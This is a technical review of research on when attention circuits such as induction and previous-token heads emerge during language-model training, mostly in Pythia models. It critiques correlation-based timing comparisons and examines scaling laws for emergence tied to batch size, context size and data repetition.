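A correlation of 0.95 between two trajectories may not mean that their timing agrees closely. Pearson correlation measures whether two trajectories are above and below their own averages at the same checkpoints. Two curves that start near zero and end on a plateau will agree at almost every checkpoint, regardless of when each one rises.

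An invented example shows how large a delay the correlation can hide. Suppose a head's score follows an S-curve in the logarithm of the training step $s$:

$$f_m(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\log_{10} s \, - \, \log_{10} m)}}$$

Here $m$ is the step at which the score reaches half its final height. The number 10 sets the steepness. With this value, the curve for $m = 1{,}000$ rises from 10% to 90% of its final height between about steps 600 and 1,660. Increasing $m$ delays the curve without changing its shape.

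The correlation depends on which checkpoints are used, and Trott's list of them contains an error. It has all 12 available checkpoints up to and including step 1,000, followed by steps 1,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000. Since step 1,000 appears twice, the list has only 15 different checkpoints instead of 16. The second "1000" could be a slip for 10,000, which would fit the sequence, or for 2,000, a step Trott mentions in describing the onset. The table shows the curves with step 10,000, and its last row gives the correlations with step 2,000.

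| Step | $m=1{,}000$ | $m=1{,}300$ | $m=2{,}000$ | $m=4{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 256 (10 checkpoints) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 512 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 50,000 to 143,000 (3 checkpoints) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Correlation with first curve** | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| **Same, with step 2,000 in place of 10,000** | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

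A curve that rises twice as late still correlates with the first at 0.97, and one that rises four times as late at 0.96, because the curves differ noticeably at only one or two of the 16 checkpoints. Replacing step 10,000 with step 2,000 makes the measure much more sensitive, because it puts a checkpoint where the curves are furthest apart. Even then, a curve that rises twice as late correlates at 0.94. So Trott's correlation of 0.99 for models of the same size is compatible with a timing difference of about 30%, and the 0.95 for different sizes with a factor of two or more.

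The R² of 0.95 has the same weakness. A single curve midway between those for $m = 1{,}000$ and $m = 2{,}000$ would fit the pair with an R² of 0.98. The correlation also doesn't depend on the curves' height, so a head that followed the same schedule as another but reached only half the attention would correlate perfectly with it.

Other measurements on Pythia models suggest that correlations this high are ordinary. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from the models' internal vectors. They tracked three measures of this information through training, and the mean correlations between models of different sizes were 0.94, 0.98 and 0.99. Quantities that rise early in training and then level off tend to correlate highly whether or not they involve the same heads.

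Correlating the changes between successive checkpoints is a more sensitive way to compare timing than correlating the scores themselves. For the curves with $m = 1{,}000$ and $m = 2{,}000$, this lowers the correlation from 0.97 to 0.75. It would also help to correlate the trajectory of previous-token attention with that of a head with an unrelated function. If those also correlated at 0.95, the agreement between models would be little evidence of anything specific to previous-token heads.

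Trott's data do support a coarser regularity. In 36 separately trained models, previous-token attention began to rise sharply between steps 512 and 2,000 of a 143,000-step training run.

### Whole circuits from 70 million parameters up

Tigges and colleagues followed entire circuits through training, over a wider range of sizes but with only one run per size. They measured behaviour in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those from 70 million to 2.8 billion. They used four tasks:

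| Task | Example prompt | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification (IOI) | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | any number above 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |

Patching every connection in every model at 154 checkpoints would have taken too long. The researchers instead used gradients, the same derivatives that guide training, to estimate how much the loss would change if they corrupted each connection. They then kept the connections with the largest estimated effects until the circuit was faithful.

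Next they scored the heads in the IOI and greater-than circuits for four known roles. Two of these roles, induction heads and successor heads, are general. Successor heads raise the logit of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The other two roles matter most for IOI. Name-mover heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the output, and copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a name that the model is already likely to repeat. For each role, they summed the scores of all the heads in the circuit at each checkpoint and normalised the resulting curve. Each trajectory therefore describes all the heads in a circuit, whereas Trott's trajectories follow whichever head is strongest.

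Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training at every model size, during or just before the improvement in IOI. Copy-suppression heads appeared over the same period but at varying speeds and strengths. Greater-than performance improved immediately after induction heads formed, and successor heads arrived at about the same time. This timing is good evidence that the heads are responsible for the behaviour, but the window is wide. It spans a factor of four in tokens, from roughly step 950 to step 3,800, and Pythia has only three checkpoints in it.

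Larger models learned faster only up to a point. On the pronoun task, all models above 70M parameters learned at about the same rate, as did all models above 160M on the greater-than task. On IOI, models from 410M to 2.8B parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned about as slowly as the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that a limit on how fast the heads can form might cap how fast models learn. Trott's largest model has 410M parameters, the size at which the gains on IOI stop, so the earlier onset Trott found in larger models may not continue beyond that size.

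The models also differ in peak learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Biderman and colleagues gave larger models a lower rate, from 0.001 in the 70M model to 0.0003 in the 410M and 0.00012 in the two largest. If greater size speeds up learning and smaller updates slow it down, the two effects could roughly cancel, which would look like a ceiling. Nobody can separate these explanations using the Pythia models alone, because size and learning rate change together.

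After the circuits formed, the heads in them changed while the behaviour stayed much the same. In the 160M model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost its role near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 took on more of that role.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit in the finished 160M model. It has three stages:

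1. Induction heads detect that one name has occurred twice. In other models, duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, also do this.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name (the "S" stands for subject).
3. Name movers copy the remaining name to the output, and copy-suppression heads push down the wrong one.

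Throughout training, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, heads with the expected role generally accounted for more than 50% of the total causal effect at each stage of the circuit, and more than 70% at the final stage. These shares did not shift dramatically when individual heads came and went, so the same mechanism persisted even as its components changed.

The strength of this result depends on how finely one divides the algorithm. Either induction heads or duplicate-token heads can satisfy the test for the first stage, and the 160M model uses only induction heads while the larger models use both. All the models therefore share an algorithm at the level of its three stages, but the 160M model detects the repetition differently from the rest, even though its heads emerged in the same window.

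### Heads that attend to a disambiguating word

Pamela Rivière and Trott studied a more specialised function in *Start Making Sense(s)*, the use of context to settle the meaning of an ambiguous noun. For example, "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's representations of the two uses of each noun and compared it with human ratings of how related the meanings were. They also looked for heads that attended from the noun to the word that settled its meaning.

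In all nine 14M seeds, attention to the disambiguating word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and performance changed sharply at similar checkpoints. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

The nine-seed result is not independent of Trott's result for previous-token heads, although it looks like a second circuit with the same pattern of consistent timing and a position that alternates between the same two layers. The nine-seed comparison used the original sentences, in which the disambiguating word always comes immediately before the noun, so any previous-token head will score well. It also used the same 14M models as Trott's study, so it may have measured many of the same heads.

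Rivière and Trott tested for this overlap in the main 14M model by inserting words between the modifier and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two leading heads in layer 3 still attended to "friendly", while the other attended to "of", as a previous-token head would. Disabling their attention reduced disambiguation performance more than disabling two other heads in the layer. The first head had more influence earlier in training and the second later, a shift much like the one between successor heads in the 160M model.

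The 410M model first improved sharply at about the same time, but its heads were much more general. Several attended to the disambiguating word regardless of its position or whether it was a noun or a verb. In the 14M model, largely separate sets of heads attended to nouns and to verbs. Heads with similar trajectories in the two models therefore had different functions, which became apparent only when the researchers changed the sentences. Disabling six of the heads in the 410M model had about a thirtieth of the effect seen in the 14M model, perhaps because other heads could perform the same function.

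### A suppressing head that starts late

Most of these studies look for the strongest head or group of heads at each checkpoint. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) instead chose one head in each finished model and traced it back through training. On IOI prompts, the Pythia models went through a period of preferring the wrong name. At step 2,000, the 160M model chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, although its loss on ordinary text was steadily falling. The same dip appeared in all nine additional 160M runs, with a mean accuracy of 28% at the lowest point.

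The researchers explain the dip by the order in which two computations develop. Early in training, a set of heads copies the repeated name to the output. When they replaced these heads' outputs with an average from prompts without a repeated name, the models' preference for the correct name improved. When they changed the name that the heads read, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name.

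A head that suppresses the repeated name develops later. In the finished model, it attends to the second mention of that name and lowers the name's logit. The table shows this head from when accuracy is lowest to the end of training.

| Model | Attention to repeated name: lowest point | Next checkpoint measured | End | Direct effect on its logit: lowest point | Next checkpoint measured | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
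| 160M | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.93 | −0.03 | −1.34 | −6.22 |
| 410M | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.34 | −0.01 | −0.25 | −2.10 |
| 1B | 0.01 | – | 0.53 | −0.03 | – | −7.27 |

The 160M and 410M models both reach their lowest accuracy at the step 2,000 checkpoint. In both, the suppressing head is almost inactive at that point and strongly active soon afterwards. Attention to the repeated name then keeps rising in the 160M model but falls by half in the 410M model, even as the 410M head's direct effect on the logit grows more than eightfold. Someone who tracked only attention would wrongly conclude that the 410M head had weakened.

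Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the head's own learning could account for the recovery by copying the head's final weights into the model at the point when its performance was lowest. This closed 35% of the gap to the finished model's performance at 160M, 68% at 410M and 41% at 1B. So the corresponding heads contribute to the recovery at all three sizes, but other parts of the models also have to change.

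A separately trained 160M model had a checkpoint every 50 steps around the dip. It reached its lowest point at step 2,850, whereas the official 160M model had already begun to recover by step 3,000. The two runs share an architecture and tokeniser, so timing can evidently differ by several hundred steps between models that look very similar. Such differences are mostly invisible when checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

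### Causes that all Pythia models share

Even if the trajectories matched exactly, the match might come from the training configuration. The original Pythia models shared their data order, so anything in the early text that favoured a particular circuit would have favoured it in all of them at the same point in training. The seeds allow a partial check because van der Wal and colleagues changed the order of the data as well as the initial weights, although *Start Making Sense(s)* describes the seeds as training on an identical sequence of batches. The software also shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so each run sees different sequences. The agreement between seeds therefore can't depend on a particular batch arriving at a particular step.

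The common timing could still depend on the overall mix of text, which was the same for every seed. Tigges and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which models learn the most frequently useful skills first. If the same skills are useful equally often in every model's training text, the models should learn them at similar times, and the common timing would reflect the Pile as much as the models.

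The other obvious candidate is the learning-rate schedule. In every Pythia run, the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak during a warm-up, then declines slowly. Van der Wal and colleagues put the end of the warm-up at around step 2,000. Previous-token attention emerges at about step 1,000, while the learning rate is still rising, and at about half its peak if the climb is linear. Some descriptions of Pythia's settings imply a longer warm-up, which would place the onset even earlier in the climb.

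A simple model shows how this could make circuits emerge closer together. With a linear warm-up of $W$ steps to a peak rate $\eta$, the learning rates up to step $s$ add up to about

$$\frac{\eta s^2}{2W}$$

Suppose a head emerges once this sum reaches some amount $c$, which happens at step $s = \sqrt{2Wc/\eta}$. A head that needs a sum four times as large as another's then takes only twice as many steps to emerge, whereas with a constant learning rate it would take four times as many. Real heads don't form by so simple a rule, but any process that depends on the total size of the updates will show some of this narrowing in relative timing.

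Using accumulated learning rate also changes the comparison between sizes. By Trott's coefficient, the 410M models reach onset after about 0.73 times as many steps as the 70M ones, and their peak learning rate is 0.3 times as high. Their accumulated learning rate at onset is therefore $0.73^2 \times 0.3$, or about a sixth, of the 70M models' value. The larger models are slightly early in steps but very early by this measure. Neither measure is the correct one, because larger networks usually need lower learning rates anyway. But a near-match in steps does not imply a near-match in how much the models had to learn.

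Other model families provide better evidence about the order of events than about their timing. Dahiya and Blondin examined two GPT-2 models that another group had trained independently. At step 1,500, information about the repeated name was already harming performance in both, while the head that would later suppress the name had almost no effect. The suppressing head and the details of the recovery differed between the two models, but the order was the same as in Pythia. In OLMo, too, the information at the repeated name was harmful early in training and useful at the end. The researchers do not claim that all these models share a circuit.

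Attention scores may also not carry over from one model family to another. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) selected heads by their attention patterns on a task and then ablated them in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and a related model, OLMoE. The procedure could be run in all three families, but it did not identify the same circuit in each. The tasks were more complex than attending to the preceding token, so the result may not apply to Trott's heads.

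The existing Pythia runs all use the same warm-up length, so we can't tell from them how much the schedule matters. The direct test would be to retrain the 14M model with a warm-up half or twice as long and see whether the onset moves. Aoyama and colleagues have run experiments of this type on induction heads and found that batch size and context size together predict when the heads form.

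## Which differences between models change when a circuit emerges?

Every Pythia model trains on the same number of tokens per update, so comparing them can't show whether that number affects when a circuit emerges. Aoyama and colleagues varied it by training GPT-2-style models from scratch, each on 1 billion tokens of English web text, with different batch sizes (sequences per update) and context sizes (tokens per sequence). They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 with the context size fixed at 1,024, and the context size from 4 to 2,048 with the batch size fixed at 16. Most of the models had 50 million parameters and two layers, the fewest layers a standard model needs to form an induction circuit.

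### Onset and slope

Aoyama and colleagues date emergence by fitting joined straight segments to the curve of the highest prefix-matching score. The scores stay low, climb abruptly and level off, so the fit has three segments. With $u$ for progress through training, the fitted curve is

$$f(u) = a + m_1 u + (m_2 - m_1)\max(0,\, u - k_1) + (m_3 - m_2)\max(0,\, u - k_2)$$

The piecewise-linear curve has slope $m_1$ up to the joint at $k_1$, then $m_2$ up to the joint at $k_2$, then $m_3$. The emergence point is $k_1$, and $m_2$ measures how steeply the score rises after that point. Aoyama and colleagues say that a setting has a "shifting" effect if it moves $k_1$ and a "slanting" effect if it changes $m_2$.

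Many other ways of dating a circuit mix up when it starts to form with how fast it grows. In an invented example, two models' scores both begin to rise from zero at update 1,000, one by 0.4 per thousand updates and the other by 0.2. A researcher who defined emergence as reaching a score of 0.4 would date the circuits to updates 2,000 and 3,000 and report a delay, even though both started to form at the same time. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, an earlier paper by Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), used this kind of threshold.

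The table gives the rank correlation between each setting and the two measures, with training counted in updates. A value of −1 for the emergence point means that every increase in the setting made the heads emerge earlier.

| Setting | Emergence point | Slope of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batch | Earlier (−1.0) | No clear change (0.29, p = 0.49) |
| Larger context | Earlier (−1.0) | Steeper (1.0) |
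| More chunks with a repeated word pair | No clear change (−0.64, p = 0.12) | Steeper (0.93, p = 0.002) |

For the last row, the researchers selected chunks of natural text so that a chosen share of them contained some pair of adjacent tokens at least twice. They kept batch size and context size the same. When only 30% of the chunks had a repeated pair, no induction head formed.

This experiment suggests why context size affects both the onset and the steepness of the rise. A longer context puts more tokens into each update, as a larger batch does, which shifts the onset. It also gives word pairs more chances to recur within a sequence, which makes the rise steeper. Repetition may also affect the onset, since a correlation of −0.64 over a handful of models is only weak evidence of no effect and would also fit a moderate shift towards earlier emergence.

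### A law for induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues then asked whether they could predict the emergence point before training a model. They added models with 125 and 350 million parameters, as well as six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion. This gave 35 models in which induction heads formed. A regression on the logarithms of batch size $B$ and context size $C$ predicts the number of updates $U$ before emergence:

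$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Doubling the batch size therefore cuts the number of updates by 23%, and doubling the context size cuts it by 35%. Model size does not appear in the formula because it had no significant effect.

The predicted and observed numbers of *tokens* before emergence correlate at 0.986, but this is almost no evidence about whether the law's exponents are right. Both token counts multiply the number of updates by the tokens per update, which the researchers set themselves and which varied by a factor of several thousand. If someone predicted the same number of updates for every model, the logarithms of the resulting token counts would still correlate at about 0.99 with those from the law, across the settings used for the 50-million-parameter and Pythia models.

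In a harder test, the researchers fitted the formula to 28 of the models and used it to predict the number of updates for the other seven. Across five different splits, the predictions accounted for 77 to 93% of the variance. This is good evidence that batch size and context size matter and that a power law describes their effects fairly well.

The exact exponents are less certain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.29 to 0.45 for batch size and 0.47 to 0.76 for context size. When the researchers trained six of the configurations with three seeds each and fitted the formula to those runs alone, the average exponents were 0.47 for batch size and 0.59 for context size. The next table compares the law with the average emergence points from those runs, converted from the logarithms in the paper's appendix.

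| Batch size | Context size | Observed updates | Updates predicted by the law | Observed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 million |

The law fits the overall pattern to within a factor of 1.6, but its errors are systematic. Increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 helped more than the law predicts, and increasing it from 128 to 512 helped less. Larger contexts also brought diminishing returns. A single power law averages over this flattening, so it probably shouldn't be extended far beyond the settings in the study.

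The learning-rate schedule may also explain part of the effect. Each of the GPT-2-style runs warmed up to the same peak learning rate over the first 1% of its updates. Every run had 1 billion tokens, so runs with fewer tokens per update had more updates and a longer warm-up. The warm-up lasted about 9,800 updates with a batch of 16 and a context of 64, but only 19 with a batch of 512 and a context of 1,024. If progress depends on the accumulated learning rate, the long warm-up delayed the first model by the equivalent of about 4,900 updates at the peak rate. That is about a quarter of the 20,300 updates it took, so the schedule could explain some of the delay but not most of it.

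### Updates or tokens?

The law gives different answers to the question of which model's circuit emerges first, depending on the training clock, the unit in which a researcher counts progress. Pythia has a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048, so the law predicts

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{1{,}024^{0.37} \times 2{,}048^{0.62}} \approx 390 \text{ updates}$$

At 2,097,152 tokens per update, this is about 0.8 billion tokens. For a model with a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, the prediction is

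$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{16^{0.37} \times 1{,}024^{0.62}} \approx 2{,}800 \text{ updates}$$

Each of these updates uses only 16,384 tokens, so the total is about 46 million tokens. The small-batch model's induction heads emerge after seven times as many updates as Pythia's, but only about an eighteenth as many tokens.

This reversal follows from the exponents. The number of tokens is $N = UBC$, so the law can also be written as

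$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

A larger batch or context makes the heads emerge after fewer updates but more tokens, because the fitted exponents for batch size and context size in the law for updates both lie between 0 and 1. If the batch exponent were 1, doubling the batch would halve the number of updates and leave the number of tokens unchanged, while if it were 0, batch size would not affect the number of updates.

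Aoyama and colleagues propose a compromise, the "token-weighted update". It weights each update by $B^{0.37}C^{0.62}$, so the total after $U$ updates is $UB^{0.37}C^{0.62}$. By this measure, both models in the example reach emergence at $e^{13.26}$, or about 574,000. The researchers chose the weighting to make emergence times agree as closely as possible, so this agreement is not evidence that the two models have the same circuit.

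The law is more useful for deciding how much of a gap needs explaining. In this example, the law predicts an eighteenfold gap in tokens from the configurations. If the small-batch model's heads emerged at 70 million tokens instead of the predicted 46 million, the discrepancy would be a factor of 1.5. That is within the law's errors for models with known settings, so it would not be a good reason to suspect a different mechanism. But a close match would also be limited evidence for the same mechanism, since nobody has measured whether a different induction algorithm would follow a different law.

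### One event with several dates

The prediction that induction heads emerge in Pythia at 0.8 billion tokens looks too early. Tigges and colleagues put their emergence soon after 2 billion tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) puts it at around step 1,000, which is also about 2 billion tokens. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) puts it at 6.3 billion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model.

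Xu's measurements help explain the differences. They compare a head's attention to the induction target with the attention the target would get if the head spread its attention evenly over other positions. For the model's leading induction head, this ratio was 0.2 at step 256, 3.9 at step 512 and 172 at step 3,000, so the rise began between steps 256 and 512, as the law predicts. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit once the ratio exceeds 50. The main analysis has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 3,000, so it dates the circuit to step 3,000, or 6.3 billion tokens. But Xu also examined step 1,000 to calibrate the method, and the highest ratio of any head was already 125 at that point.

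So the same event in the same model can be dated to 0.8, 2 or 6.3 billion tokens, depending on how emergence is measured. These differences are larger than the effects of most settings that researchers want to study. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses another definition, in which a capability emerges when the right token becomes the model's top prediction. It estimates the date as the midpoint between the first checkpoint where this happens and the one before it. Any comparison of emergence times has to use one definition and one set of checkpoints.

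### How repetitive must the text be?

Aoyama and colleagues separated two properties of repetition to find out what the training text must contain for induction heads to form at all. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. *Reliability* is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats (the second A, B, E and F), so the frequency is 0.4. The second A and the second E are followed by the same tokens as before, B and F. The second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the last F. The reliability is therefore two out of four, or 0.5.

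The researchers generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real English and set the frequency and reliability in the second half of each 64-token sequence. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities. The final prefix-matching scores showed a clear boundary, which they described with the formula

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

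The fitted model predicts a score of one half along this curve. Scores are lower below the curve, and no induction heads form far below it.

| Frequency | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

Reliability matters more than frequency for whether induction heads form. They formed in models trained on text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, even though both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs because the product of the two values is the same. This makes sense because at a reliability of 0.1, a head that copied the earlier successor would be wrong nine times out of ten.

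The boundary doesn't apply directly to natural text. In the web text from the researchers' main experiments, 64-token sequences have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07. At that frequency, the formula requires a reliability of about 0.30. Doubling the frequency, to allow for the artificial text having repeats only in its second half, lowers the requirement to about 0.23, which is still well above 0.07. Yet induction heads formed in models trained on natural text with a context of 64.

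A likely reason is that some words predict what follows them much better than others, and an average hides this. In English, a repeated "the" does little to predict the next word, while a repeated first name is often followed by the same surname. The artificial text had no such differences, because the researchers applied the same repetition rates to every token. They leave open whether this is a reasonable simulation of natural language. A model trained on real text could learn induction from a minority of very reliable words, even when average reliability is low.

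In further experiments with fully synthetic languages, heads reached high prefix-matching scores only if the probability of a token depended on the token before it. Without this dependence, no heads scored well even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only if the language also had categories of similar words and a few very common words alongside many rare ones, as natural languages do. These two properties did not matter away from the boundary.

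Some of the models without prefix matching still behaved as if they had induction heads: they had heads that raised the logit of the right token, and they often completed repeated pairs correctly. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that such heads might reveal an alternative mechanism for induction. If so, changing the data can affect which mechanism a model learns as well as when it learns it. A study that tracked only prefix matching would miss the alternative and record that no induction mechanism had emerged.

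Other researchers have deliberately used training data to prevent induction. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes training models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters on data in which induction cannot predict the next token, in order to suppress copying.

### Do longer contexts help or hinder?

In the experiments with natural text, longer contexts made induction heads emerge after fewer updates. Two studies of synthetic tasks found the opposite. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained small transformers on associative recall. Each sequence consists of pairs of tokens followed by a query, which is the first token of one of the pairs, and the model has to produce the second. Transformers typically solve this with an induction head. The number of training steps before accuracy reached 5% followed the power law

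$$T = 0.55 \times N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79} \times N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

Here $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ is the number of pairs in the context. Doubling the number of pairs makes the circuit take almost five times as long to emerge.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer on a similar task. With $N$ pairs in the context, the time until an induction head emerges is $\Theta(N^2)$, meaning that for large $N$ it lies between two constant multiples of $N^2$. The induction head therefore takes about four times as long to emerge when the number of pairs doubles.

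The proof traces the delay to untrained attention heads, which spread their attention evenly. Such a head retrieves an average of everything in the context, and the right answer makes up only about $1/N$ of that average, so the output layer takes time proportional to $N$ to learn from it. The second attention layer then learns to find the right pair, using information that the untrained first layer also retrieves only weakly. Its gradient is proportional to $1/N^2$, so this step takes time proportional to $N^2$. Attention from each label to the item before it, the function of a previous-token head, emerges last. It emerges quickly because the rest of the circuit provides a strong signal by then.

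Measuring training in tokens instead of steps doesn't resolve this conflict. Longer contexts do delay emergence in the natural-text experiments if we count tokens, but the synthetic studies found a delay in steps, which would be even larger in tokens because each step would also contain more of them. In the natural-text experiments with a batch size of 16, increasing the context length from 256 to 2,048 reduced the number of steps before emergence from 6,700 to 2,900. Growth with the square of the context length would have multiplied it by 64.

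Aoyama and colleagues propose that a longer context speeds up emergence by putting more tokens into each update and containing more repeated pairs, but slows it down by making the right earlier token harder to find among the alternatives. In ordinary language modelling, the first two effects would usually outweigh the third, while the synthetic tasks isolate the third.

The details of the synthetic tasks support this explanation. A language model learns from a prediction at every position, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens gives it about twice as many predictions to learn from as one of 1,024. In the two synthetic tasks, only the answer to the final query counts towards the loss, however long the sequence is. Muşat and colleagues also assume that each update uses the average gradient over all possible data, so extra tokens couldn't make the updates less noisy. In the basic version of each task,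 longer sequences contain more distractors but no more repetition. When Zucchet and colleagues added repetition within the context, emergence came up to four times sooner.

Signs of the third effect also appear in natural text. In the three-seed runs with a batch size of 16, each doubling of the context from 64 to 256 cut the number of updates by about 42%. From 256 to 1,024, each doubling cut it by 31%, and the last doubling, to 2,048, cut it by only 11%. In a separate series with a batch size of 128, the largest contexts may even have delayed emergence. Aoyama and colleagues call retrieval difficulty a plausible cause of this and say it is still unclear whether the reversal is systematic.

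One could easily test this explanation by training language models with increasingly long contexts, while computing the loss on a fixed number of predictions per sequence and choosing text with a constant rate of repetition. If the explanation is right, longer contexts should then delay induction heads in natural text too. For now, the exponent for context size is best understood as the net result of competing effects in one kind of training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2024) studies such effects by isolating the subcircuits that have to form.

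### Does model size matter?

Aoyama and colleagues concluded that when induction heads emerge does not depend on model size, which had an exponent of −0.003 (p = 0.97) in their regression. Trott found that previous-token attention begins earlier in larger Pythia models, with an exponent of −0.18. The findings could differ because of how training time was measured, which type of head was studied or how onset was measured.

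The choice between measuring training in updates and in tokens can't be responsible. Every model in Trott's sample has the same number of tokens per update, so changing from updates to tokens multiplies every onset by the same factor. The regression by Aoyama and colleagues covers models with different numbers of tokens per update. Since $\log N = \log U + \log B + \log C$, where $N$ is the number of tokens, $U$ the number of updates, $B$ the batch size and $C$ the context size, changing to tokens adds exactly 1 to the coefficients for batch size and context size and doesn't change the one for model size.

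How onset is measured is a more likely reason. Larger models have taller curves, which tend to cross Trott's fixed thresholds earlier, but height alone would not move the first joint of a piecewise-linear fit. Aoyama and colleagues also repeated their regression with logit attribution and with two measures of how well the model completes repeated sequences, and model size had no significant effect on any of them.

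Another possibility is that the two types of head respond differently to model size. Larger models might form previous-token heads sooner but induction heads no sooner, because induction heads also depend on some other part of the circuit. There is little evidence on this. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 in all seven Pythia models they studied, which is consistent with model size having no effect. But they examined only eight checkpoints per model, too few to reveal a difference of the magnitude Trott reports. Aoyama and Wilcox found that batch size affects the timing of an attention pattern that reflects sentence syntax, much as it affects the timing of induction heads. It is unknown whether the timing of that pattern is also independent of model size.

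The disagreement may be smaller than it appears. The 95% confidence interval for the size exponent of induction heads runs from −0.13 to 0.125. Trott's estimate has a standard error of 0.05, which gives an interval from about −0.28 to −0.08. An exponent of −0.1 lies within both, so the finding of no significant effect doesn't rule out an effect of size. With that exponent, induction heads in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model would emerge after about 63% as many updates as in the 70-million-parameter one, a gap that can fall between two neighbouring checkpoints.

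The samples also differ. Trott's includes models with 14 million parameters, far smaller than any in the regression, and the size effect might be strongest among the smallest models. In Pythia, size is also confounded with learning rate, because the peak rate falls as models get larger. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak rate for all the models they trained, so those models are a cleaner test of size, although the largest has only 350 million parameters.

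On this evidence, differences in measurement and ordinary statistical error could explain the whole disagreement, without any difference between the two types of head. Someone could check this without training new models by scoring both types of head in Trott's 36 models and applying both definitions of onset. Model size may also affect whether a capability appears more than when it appears. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, some of the smaller Pythia models never learned a repetition task, depending on the seed.

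### Does an early start change the final model?

Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether two models whose induction heads emerge at different times converge on similar solutions, and so differ only in timing, or end up using context in different ways.

The paper's only evidence on whether earlier emergence is better is the models' loss on held-out text at the end of training. The researchers measured it on 64-token chunks so that models trained with long contexts had no advantage. At a context size of 1,024, raising the batch size from 4 to 64 made induction heads emerge earlier and lowered the final loss. Above 64, the loss rose again, while the emergence point changed little after a batch size of 128, so earlier emergence did not always come with a lower final loss.

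The higher loss of models trained with a batch size of 512 doesn't show that emergence time affects the final model. Every run used 1 billion tokens, so these models had an eighth as many updates as those with a batch size of 64, which alone could explain the difference. Loss is also a poor way to tell which mechanism a model uses.

A better experiment would change when the heads emerge while keeping the rest of training as similar as possible. For example, researchers could give one of two models more repetitive text briefly, early in training, then train both on the same data and compare their final circuits. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) takes a related approach, using knowledge of circuits to design training data and comparing the resulting models at equal compute.

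The comparison would have to go beyond which heads are active, because the active heads change within a single run. Xu compared the heads in Pythia 1B that passed the test for induction when the circuit first appeared with those that passed at the end of training. Only a third of the heads that passed at either point passed at both. One of the two strongest heads at first had fallen to the threshold by the end, and another head that had not passed at first had become strongly selective. Two models could therefore finish with different induction heads even if their circuits had emerged at the same time.

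## Can a delay be traced to one part of a circuit?

Aoyama and colleagues found that batch size and context size largely predict when induction heads form. But their law describes the circuit as a whole, and an induction circuit has several parts, any of which could cause the delay. Singh and colleagues studied these parts using a model that trains in seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. They trained it repeatedly with some parts of the circuit supplied ready-made from the start.

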